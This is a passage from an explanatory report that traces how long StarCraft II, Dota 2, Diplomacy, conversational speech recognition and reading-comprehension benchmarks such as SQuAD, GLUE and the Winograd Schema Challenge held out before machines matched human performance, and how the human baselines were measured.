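StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy, builds an army and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In 2003 Michael Buro, also at the University of Alberta, proposed real-time strategy games as a new challenge for AI. About a decade of competitions between StarCraft programs followed. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues concluded that the best entrants had simplified the game, used superhuman abilities or relied on hand-written parts, and none had come close to the top players.

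In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, announced that they would open the game to AI research. The paper *StarCraft II* (2017) released the software and described the eventual test, in which programs would play full games on the maps that human competitors use and be ranked by their wins and losses.

AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the first wins over professionals by AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, to December 2018, when it beat TLO 5–0 and then MaNa 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with different units. TLO had to play Protoss, which is not his usual race, and every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, as Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher,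 pointed out.

The argument that followed was about the interface. A human sees one screen of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest, but in its ten wins AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units at once. For a live game during the broadcast, DeepMind used a new version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it. One commenter on the forum report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) said "10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it" would be a fairer summary, though a single loss proves little.

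Players also objected to AlphaStar's speed. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, a plausible rate for a human, but according to a post on Hive Workshop, a gaming forum, it exceeded 1,000 effective actions a minute at one point against MaNa, while professionals rarely exceed 300. Such speed can let a player move every soldier separately in a battle and win with a worse plan.

Whether a program's speed should be limited depends on what the challenge is for. Nobody asked Deep Blue to calculate more slowly, because calculating is part of playing chess well and everyone involved accepted that the machine would be faster at it. Researchers chose StarCraft to test planning with incomplete information, and fast clicking lets a program win without much planning, which is a reason to limit its clicking speed.

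DeepMind accepted most of the criticism. DeepMind (2019) described its next test that October. AlphaStar now saw the game through a camera, obeyed stricter limits on its actions that DeepMind had worked out with TLO, and played all three races. It played on Blizzard's public server, on the same maps as everyone else, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race. DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players.

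About two players in every thousand were still above AlphaStar, and they are the ones who win championships. Its result was very strong under fair conditions, but it did not meet the standard Deep Blue met by beating the world champion in a match. The result came 16 years after Buro's proposal and three years after DeepMind's announcement.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, while the program it describes made roughly 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game of Dota 2. At each decision the program chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, while a Go player has a few hundred at most.

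OpenAI started with one-on-one matches. Under the usual rules, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower (Synced, 2018). OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a timeline. In early June 2017 the program beat a tester from the weakest 15% of players. On 7 August it beat three professionals, losing one of nine games, and on 11 August it beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's main tournament.

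Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that the program could play only one hero, and only against that same hero. He advised readers to assume that whatever a demonstration leaves out does not work yet. OpenAI let the public play the program at the tournament, and over more than 1,000 games people found three kinds of trick that beat it. In one, the player lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the program's tower fell.

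OpenAI then turned to the five-player game, for which it had been collecting recordings of expert games since November 2016. Its program, OpenAI Five, learned by playing against itself. In August 2018 it lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International. From October 2018 to February 2019 it won all ten of its games against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

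Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five beat the champions, OG, but in a reduced game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, which cut the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. OG therefore could not pick a hero unfamiliar to the program. OpenAI also removed items that let one player control several units, and hand-written rules decided which equipment to buy. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the 250 or so that people typically need, but it received all the visible information at once, while a human has to click around the map.

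Two games are also a small sample. A few days after the match, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that count as wins because the humans abandoned them. Without those games, the figure is 99.0%. Still, 29 teams beat the program at least once.

The training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days, or just over two years of work for a machine performing a quadrillion operations a second. Part of that effort went into adapting to changes in the game and in OpenAI's own software. Berner and colleagues later trained a new version from scratch on the final setup in two months, with a fifth of the computation. It won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten OG.

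OpenAI's system beat OG at a restricted version of Dota 2 in April 2019, 20 months after OpenAI said publicly that it was working on the five-player game. The win does not show that the system could beat OG at the full game, which has a hundred more heroes.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Armies are about equally strong, so a player can rarely advance without help from a neighbour. Before each turn, players talk in private, then secretly write their orders, which all take effect together. They don't have to keep their promises. A program therefore has to plan its moves, persuade people and judge whether they are lying.

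In 1988 the computer scientists Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described Diplomat, a program that negotiated in Diplomacy. Much of the later work used "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages. In 2020 researchers at Facebook built a no-press program that ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website. Its successor, Cicero, combined a language model with a planning system and played the full game, including negotiation. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

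This place in the top 10% is a much weaker result than Deep Blue's or AlphaGo's, though it sometimes appears beside them in lists of games that machines have won. In chess, a program reached a comparable level about two decades before Deep Blue's victory. Chess 4.7 was already stronger than nearly all players when it won a game against Levy in 1978. The gap can also be short, as in Go, where AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only five months after beating the much weaker Fan Hui. A percentile is therefore a poor guide to how soon a program will beat the champion. It also depends on who else is in the league, and the best Diplomacy players may not have joined this one.

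Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined how much Cicero's messages contributed to its wins. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play, and used a formal representation of meaning to separate the messages' tactical content from the rest of the language. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was poor at deception and persuasion, and the researchers concluded that it won through strategy. Researchers had chosen Diplomacy mainly because it involves negotiation, which chess does not, and this was the part of the game Cicero handled least well.

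### General language models at the same games

The programs above were each built for one game, but general language models can now play some of these games from a written description alone. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had off-the-shelf models play Diplomacy with messages and found that larger models did best and smaller ones played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model further on the no-press game, which has no messages, and had it play one power while copies of an earlier program played the other six. It won 22.3% of its games against a set of such programs, compared with the 14.3% (one in seven) that an equal player would win. Both studies used programs as opponents, so neither result shows progress towards beating human champions.

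The best evidence on poker comes from *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), in which ten leading models available in February 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against each other. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers dealt every sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 milli-big-blinds a hand, and was the only model with an advantage over every other.

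That is close to DeepStack's margin over professionals, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because a win rate depends on the opponents. GPT-5 mini, the weakest model, lost 949 a hand, more than it would have lost by folding every time. Skill at chess didn't carry over to poker, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best of the models at chess but lost money at poker.

A fairer test would use an opponent of known strength. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers play their models against a commercial poker program that has beaten Slumbot, a past winner of the yearly computer poker competition.

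### How the starting date changes the count

The table counts from two starting dates for each game, the first research proposal and the winning laboratory's announcement. For poker, the dates are the year of Loki and the winning laboratory's first public match. Nobody seems to have proposed Dota 2 specifically before OpenAI did, so its first date is that of Buro's proposal for the whole genre.

The second count is much shorter in every case except limit hold'em, where the same group started and finished the research. This is partly because laboratories choose when to start. DeepMind took on StarCraft II after AlphaGo had shown what its methods could do, and OpenAI announced its five-player Dota 2 project only after its one-on-one program had beaten professionals. The second count therefore measures how long a well-funded team needs once it thinks it can win, which in these games was two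 or three years.

| Game | Result | Did it beat the best humans? | Years from first research proposal | Years from winning laboratory's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, two players | Polaris, 2008 | It beat a team of professionals | 11 (from 1997) | 11 (from 1997) |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | Libratus, 2017 | Yes, four specialists | 20 (from 1997) | 2 (from 2015) |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | No, above 99.8% of active players | 16 (from 2003) | 3 (from 2016) |
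| Dota 2, 17 heroes | OpenAI Five, 2019 | Yes, the world champions | 16 (from 2003) | 2 (from 2017) |
| Diplomacy with messages | Cicero, 2022 | No, top 10% of an online league | 34 (from 1988) | 2 (from 2020) |

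## How long did speech recognition take to reach human level?

As with image recognition, the date when speech recognition reached human level depends on the human error rate used for comparison. For conversational speech, researchers measured that rate carefully only in 2016 and 2017, when machines were already close to it, and two groups got different results.

### From ten digits to telephone calls

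In 1952 engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a machine that recognised the ten spoken digits. To make it work well, they had to adjust it to each speaker's voice, and the speaker had to pause between digits.

Seventeen years later John Pierce, a senior research manager at the same laboratory, attacked the field in a letter to an acoustics journal, *Whither Speech Recognition?* (1969). He compared its attraction to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. He argued that people follow speech because they know the language and can guess what the speaker means, and that a machine without that knowledge would stay limited to small vocabularies and careful speakers. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years.

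The US defence research agency DARPA disagreed, and in 1971 it began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected sentences from cooperative speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with few errors of meaning. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met this written target in 1976 with 1,011 words, so the challenge stood for five years. Harpy succeeded partly because speakers could use only sentences that fitted a fixed grammar, the kind of limit Pierce had described.

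Later tasks removed the limits one at a time. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists the tasks in order: commands from a small vocabulary, newspaper text read aloud, broadcast news and telephone conversation. Machines reached human level on read speech first. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the developers of the Deep Speech 2 system claimed in 2015 that it could compete with human transcribers on read English.

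Conversation is harder to transcribe because people hesitate, restart their sentences and swallow words. The main collection of recorded conversations is Switchboard, for which Texas Instruments recorded about 2,400 telephone calls in 1990 and 1991. In each call, a pair of strangers discussed an assigned topic. Researchers got access to the recordings in about 1992, so this section counts from that year.

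### How word error rate works

The usual score for speech recognition is the *word error rate*. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript made by people and counts the words the machine replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions). The rate is the total number of these errors divided by the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "I think we should go to the lake on Sunday", which has ten words, and the machine writes "I think we should go the late on a Sunday". It has left out "to", turned "lake" into "late" and added "a". Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30%. Leaving out "to" counts as much as getting "lake" wrong, although only the second error changes the meaning much. A machine that adds many words can have an error rate above 100%.

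Since 2000 most groups have tested on the same recordings, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose that year. The Switchboard part has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. The CallHome part is similar in size and contains calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually.

### The plateau and the drop

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews twenty years of results, and later papers from IBM and Microsoft extend the series.

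| Date | Group | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% (earlier test recordings) |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% (that year's test recordings) |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
| January 2020 | IBM | 4.7% |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

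Progress stalled in the mid-2000s at an error rate of around 15%, according to Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. It resumed in 2011, when researchers began using deep neural networks in place of the earlier statistical models to match slices of sound to units of speech. By 2015 several groups could reach 12% to 14% with simpler systems than the one IBM used in 2004.

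Microsoft's system of October 2016 uses neural networks that take a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and estimate which of about 9,000 units of speech it belongs to. A search combines these estimates with counts of how often short runs of words occur, and keeps up to 500 candidate transcripts of each utterance. Other neural networks, trained to predict words from their context, then rescore the candidates. Finally, several complete systems vote on each word. Rescoring cut one sound network's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%, and the vote among systems brought the rate down to 5.8%.

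Pierce was therefore half right. Recognizing speech did depend heavily on knowing which words tend to follow which, but a machine could learn this from statistics on millions of words of transcripts, with nothing like a native speaker's understanding.

### Whose error rate counts as human?

For years researchers put the human error rate at 4%. The figure came from a 1997 survey whose only source was a "personal communication". Xiong and colleagues measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the NIST test without saying so. One transcriber typed each segment from scratch and a second corrected it. They got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. In the report's revised version of February 2017, the machine got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong, and the researchers declared human parity.

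On Switchboard, the machine made about 21 fewer errors than the human transcribers in 21,400 words. That difference is well within chance, as Stolcke and Droppo (2017) confirmed in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. The journal version of the Microsoft report has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and claims only that such systems are "approximating human parity" when they have enough matching training data.

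IBM's researchers thought 5.9% looked too high for the human error rate, so they ran a test with the transcription company Appen. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) describe it in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Appen picked three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech, and a fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. The researchers announced a record but said the system was still short of human performance.

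The other two transcribers finished at 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard, so IBM's machine had already beaten one of three carefully chosen and checked professionals. The 5.1% figure also understates human error, because the researchers chose the best transcriber by their scores on the test itself.

The gap on CallHome is much wider, and most of it comes from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better because they could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard isolated segments, as the machine did. They add that people could do better if more of them worked on each call or discussed their disagreements. On other telephone recordings, very careful transcribers differed from each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, and quick ones differed on 9.6%.

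Both figures are correct. Microsoft measured the accuracy a customer gets from a transcription company, while IBM came closer to measuring how accurately people can transcribe. The choice of figure changes the date machines reached human level by ten months on Switchboard and by four and a half years on CallHome.

| Human standard | Switchboard | First machine to match it | CallHome | First machine to match it |
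|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ordinary commercial transcription | 5.9% | October 2016 (5.8%) | 11.3% | October 2016 (11.0%) |
| IBM's best of three checked transcribers | 5.1% | August 2017 (5.1%) | 6.8% | May 2021 (6.8%) |

Some later claims also depend on which human error rate is used. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, reported a 5.0% error rate for a system that runs only about a second behind the speaker. They took human performance to be around 5.5%, but against IBM's figure their margin shrinks to a tenth of a point.

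### Doubts about the test itself

Of the 40 Switchboard speakers in the test, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues argued in 2017 that this helps the machine, because its networks are good at memorising voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's system did worse on the four new speakers, with an average error of 7.5% against 5.9% for the others. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four were probably harder to understand, though four speakers are too small a sample to be sure.

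Results on other recordings are a stronger reason for doubt. Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020), in *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model...*, cut IBM's error rate to 4.7%, the first figure in the series clearly below 5.1%. A year later, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reached 4.3%. But this system made more errors than people on three similar tests. It scored 6.3% and 5.2% on NIST's 2002 and 2004 telephone tests, against 6.0% and 4.7% for people. On the two halves of the 2003 test it scored 7.2% and 5.9%, against 4.5% for people. The IBM researchers said that the overlap in speakers, settings tuned on the test and an overestimate of human error might explain the system's lead on the famous test.

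The reference transcripts have errors as well. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a linguist to correct them. Most of the changes restored contractions, which NIST's software had always expanded, turning "I'm" into "I am". With corrected transcripts and looser rules for sounds such as "uh-huh", the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell to 2.3%. The two best human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. Since the linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but no machine's, any bias in the corrections probably favoured people. This is the best evidence that a machine had passed commercial transcribers on Switchboard. It also shows that scoring could shift a result by two points, more than the 0.8-point gap between two human figures that researchers had argued over.

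### The standing times

| Start event | Year | Years to matching Microsoft's human figure (2016) | Years to matching IBM's (2017) | Years to clearly beating IBM's (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs' digit recogniser | 1952 | 64 | 65 | 68 |
| DARPA's programme | 1971 | 45 | 46 | 49 |
| Switchboard corpus | 1992 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| NIST's test recordings | 2000 | 16 | 17 | 20 |

The best end date is August 2017, when a machine matched the stricter of the two measured human standards. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) also lists Switchboard under 2017, though it says only that Microsoft and IBM came "within close range" of parity. Counting from the Switchboard corpus, the challenge stood for 25 years, five times as long as ImageNet did from its first contest. The 65 years from 1952 to 2017 cover a series of different tasks, the first of which was recognizing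 ten digits spoken by one voice.

Microsoft claimed human accuracy on Switchboard sooner than people in the field expected. Only 17 months earlier, in May 2015, Saon and colleagues had written that machines could reach it within the next decade. However, they had in mind the old 4% figure for human error, which no machine in the table above reached under the official scoring. Even in January 2017, the blogger srconstantin, who had charted progress on many AI tasks, wrote that speech recognition was still far from human accuracy.

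### What Switchboard left open

Humans and machines can have equal error rates but make different errors. On Switchboard, Microsoft's system transcribed "uh" as "uh-huh" 29 times, while human transcribers did so four times. Speakers use "uh" to show that they want to keep talking, and listeners use "uh-huh" to encourage them to continue. Still, when Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of faulty transcripts, the visitors picked out the human one in only 188 of 353 attempts, about as often as they would have by guessing.

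Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, examined the same transcripts and found that people mostly leave words out, while machines mostly get them wrong. Human transcribers skip many of the small noises that speakers use to take turns. A machine that holds conversations needs to catch these noises, so it may have to transcribe better than people do.

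The recordings are also easy. Switchboard is not noisy, and its speakers are native speakers of American English who don't represent the present population of the United States. Mansfield and colleagues cite Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), who tested several leading systems on interviews and found an average error rate more than 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. Success on clean calls is weak evidence of success on noisy or strongly accented speech.

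Switchboard recordings contain little overlapping speech, because each end of a call is recorded separately. Two CallHome recordings suggest that errors rise when speakers share a recording. In both, a second person joined in at one end of the line. Microsoft's 2016 system, which assumed one speaker per end, got 37.5% and 64.7% of the second speakers' words wrong, compared with an average of 11% on CallHome.

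Determining when a machine reaches human level under these conditions requires human scores on the same difficult recordings, not scores from Switchboard. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* gives 5.8% as the low end of human error, a figure that comes from the telephone studies, and adds that accented speech may be harder for human transcribers too. If so, a machine that gets 8% of a non-native speaker's words wrong could be worse or better than a professional transcriber.

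## How fast did reading-comprehension and language tests fall?

Machines can transcribe speech without understanding it, so researchers test understanding by giving them a text and asking questions about it. Machines reached the human score on four well-known tests of this kind within 20 months of each test's release. An older one, the Winograd Schema Challenge, lasted more than eight years.

### SQuAD

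In June 2016 researchers at Stanford released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a run of words in the passage. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give the example of a passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct answer is "gravity".

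SQuAD has two scores. *Exact match* is the share of answers that match a human answer word for word, ignoring articles and punctuation. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If a system answers "monsoon trough" and the human answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match is zero. The F1 is 67%, because both of the system's words are right but, leaving out "the", they cover only two of the four words in the human answer.

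For the human baseline, crowd workers answered each test question at least three times, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. One worker's answer, marked against the others, scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. In the revised edition, SQuAD 1.1, the human scores are 82.3% and 91.2%. Most of the human "errors" were disagreements about where a phrase should begin or end. A system trained on nearly 90,000 of the workers' answers can probably learn their habits in choosing these boundaries, which a newcomer to the task can't. *NewsQA* (2016), by another team, reported a lower human F1 on SQuAD, 80.7%, using a different method.

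In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba beat the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 with 82.65% and 82.44%, so the test stood for 19 months. Microsoft's margin over the human score was about 33 of the 9,533 test questions. The human F1 score stood longer, but the best system had reached an F1 score of 95% by May 2019, according to the AI Index.

SQuAD also had the weakness that every question had an answer somewhere in the passage, so a system could choose the phrase that looked most closely related to the question without checking that the passage supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passages don't answer. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a careless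 reader will give as the answer.

For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers collected about five human answers to each question and took the majority vote, which scored 89.5% on F1. The best system they tested scored 66.3%, while a program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9%. According to the AI Index, the best system had reached 90% by June 2019, so machines took at most a year to pass the human score.

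### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, which came out in spring 2018, averages a system's scores on nine existing tests of English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, wanted to reward systems that carry over what they learn from one task to another, so they included tasks with few training examples. One task gives two statements and asks whether the first implies the second. For example, a report that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer does not imply that Christopher Reeve had an accident. (He did have one, but the report doesn't mention it.)

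GLUE had no human score for its nine tasks until 2019, when Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman tested crowd workers, who scored 87.1 overall. On the implication task, the workers practised on 20 examples and had to get at least 65% right to continue. The majority vote of five workers was correct on 93.6% of 500 items. Machines passed the overall human score in June 2019, within six months of its appearance and, by the AI Index's count, 13 months after GLUE's release. In early July the best system, XLNet, scored 88.4, but it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

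The replacement, SuperGLUE, was already out by then. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) received about 30 proposals for tasks and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT, a leading language model. One of the eight tasks they kept is to identify causes and effects. Given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the system must decide whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass.

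Four of the human scores for SuperGLUE's eight tasks came from earlier papers. For the other four, crowd workers practised on 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. Five of them then voted on each of 100 test items. The human average over the eight tasks was 89.8, and the best BERT system scored 71.5. The researchers expected the gap to be hard to close, but Google's T5 reached 88.9 within five months. Closing the last point took over a year. By early January 2021, systems from Microsoft and Google had scored 90.3 and 90.2, so SuperGLUE stood for 20 months.

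These margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the human score. The human score of 89% on SuperGLUE's yes/no questions, for example, comes from 100 items, so chance alone can move it by about six points in either direction.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and published it in 2011 as a replacement for Turing's test. Its best-known item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The test-taker must say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each such pair, picked at random, so a rule such as "choose the noun nearest to the pronoun" is right half the time on average. Levesque named the items after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained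 the first example.

Levesque and his collaborators expected people to score close to 100%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tested by other researchers scored 92.1% on about half of the standard collection and 96.1% on the version that GLUE uses. For years machines did little better than guess. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, which used pronoun problems of about the same difficulty but without the paired sentences. The best program got 58% right. In May 2019 a system by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. That November another team reached 90.1% using Facebook's RoBERTa model.

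That is still two points below the human score of 92.1%, so no machine had outscored people. But November 2019 counts as the fall because Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the challenge, accepted that scores above 90% had defeated it.

| Test | Counted from | Human score | Date of fall | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% (exact match) | January 2018 | 19 months |
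| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 89.5% (F1) | June 2019 at the latest | 12 months at most |
| GLUE | May 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 13 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | 92% to 96% | November 2019 (90.1%) | about 100 months |

### One method behind most of the falls

Until about 2018, a team usually built a program for one language task and trained it mainly on that task's examples. The newer method begins with *pretraining*, in which a neural network is trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, for instance by predicting words that the researchers have hidden. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. In *fine-tuning*, the researchers copy the network, add a small output layer for the task, and train it briefly on the task's examples. For their SuperGLUE baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a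 separate copy of BERT for each task, going through that task's training examples at most ten times.

Scores on GLUE rose as pretraining improved. The best system whose pretraining covered only single words scored 63.7. ELMo, an early pretrained model, scored 66.5, OpenAI's GPT 72.8, BERT 80.2 and XLNet 88.4, above the human score of 87.1. On the Winograd sentences, OpenAI's GPT-2 got 70.7% right without fine-tuning. RoBERTa got 90.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, about 40,000 pronoun problems that crowd workers wrote.

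The lack of a collection of training examples helps to explain why the Winograd challenge lasted so long. SuperGLUE's designers accepted only tasks that already had public training data. Levesque's group deliberately supplied none, because they wanted to test programs that could already work out what pronouns refer to. They would have struggled to supply much anyway, since Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, produced only about three pairs an hour.

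These falls were therefore not independent. RoBERTa was among the leading systems on GLUE and the first to reach 90% on the Winograd sentences. The tests also share material. GLUE includes one task made from SQuAD questions and another made from Winograd sentences, and SuperGLUE kept the Winograd task in a different form. SQuAD 1.1 is a partial exception, because it fell nine months before BERT appeared. Pretraining still helped there, as adding ELMo to one SQuAD program raised its exact match from 72.1% to 78.6%. Reading the five falls on a chart of standing times as five separate signs of faster progress would largely count one invention, pretraining, several times.

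### How much the scores overstated

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who later worked on SQuAD 2.0, tested sixteen published systems on SQuAD passages with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. The systems' average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. Systems trained on similar sentences were misled much less often, so the weakness came partly from the training data. But SQuAD 2.0 was difficult even for systems trained on its unanswerable questions. The type of system that scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1 scored 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0.

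Other tests contained shortcuts that their makers hadn't noticed. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reviews many of them (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Crowd workers asked to write a statement contradicting another often just added a negative word, so a program could guess the relation between the two statements surprisingly well by reading only the second. On items for which such cues gave the wrong answer, BERT dropped from near-human accuracy to chance or below. On a test of factual questions, the BART system fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in the training data.

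The Winograd sentences had the same problem, despite their careful design. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so word counts give the answer. Kocijan and colleagues report that such simple associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. They also cite researchers who found that models' scores fell significantly after they tightened the scoring and corrected for these patterns and for leaks from the training text.

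Declerck and colleagues also found faults in how human performance was measured that made machines look better. SuperGLUE's human score for yes/no questions comes from only 3% of the test items. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have made them careless. Some of the official answers are also wrong. One item asks what can change an object's motion, and its answer key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass". A person who understands the passage will lose marks on such an item, but a machine can lose fewer if its training data contain the same quirks.

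None of this proves that people were still better. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that language models were superhuman, but that fairer tests were needed before anyone could claim the opposite.

### Harder versions of the tests

Machines soon did well on many of the harder versions too. SQuAD 2.0, a repaired version of SQuAD, fell faster than the original. WinoGrande's makers removed the problems that simple classifiers could solve, so that only real progress in reasoning would raise scores. By 2022 a system called UNICORN had solved 91.2% of the remaining problems, against 94% for people. Kocijan and colleagues think large language models would probably also solve Winograd sentences on subjects the original collection leaves out.

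But UNICORN had trained on WinoGrande's own examples, and some flawed problems had passed the filter. In one, the question is which of two patients, one with bipolar disorder and one with anxiety, had terrible nerves. A program can answer it just by knowing that "anxiety" and "nerves" often occur together. A high score after practice on the same kind of problem is weaker evidence than a high score on an unfamiliar kind. KataGo raised a similar doubt at Go, because new attacks still worked after it was retrained against earlier ones.

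In 2022, models that chose the right answer to a Winograd question often still failed to pick the right explanation for the answer. In SuperGLUE's word-meaning task, a system has to decide whether a word such as "board" means the same thing in two sentences. The leading systems of 2023 scored between 77% and 78%, compared with 80% for people. An early version of ChatGPT scored 64.6% without fine-tuning, but that result is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

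How much a fall matters also depends on what people think the test measures. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the use of GLUE and SuperGLUE, each a particular set of tasks, as general markers of progress in language. Bowman, who worked on both, told the AI Index in 2019 that researchers were solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up" but had not solved language understanding in any satisfying way.

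The Winograd case is the clearest, because its designers meant it to test common sense and later agreed that it didn't. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that people would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, concluded that he was right. They now doubt that any collection of short questions of a single type can test common sense. They suggest having machines read long documents and answer questions in their own words, although such answers are much harder to mark.

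## How fast have reasoning and mathematics benchmarks fallen?

Around 2020, test makers moved from reading passages to harder material such as professional exams, competition mathematics, puzzles that reading more doesn't help solve, and problems that take specialists days. Machines took three to six years to pass the best-known tests set between 2019 and 2021, but at most 15 months to pass those set since 2023.

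### MMLU, MATH and GPQA

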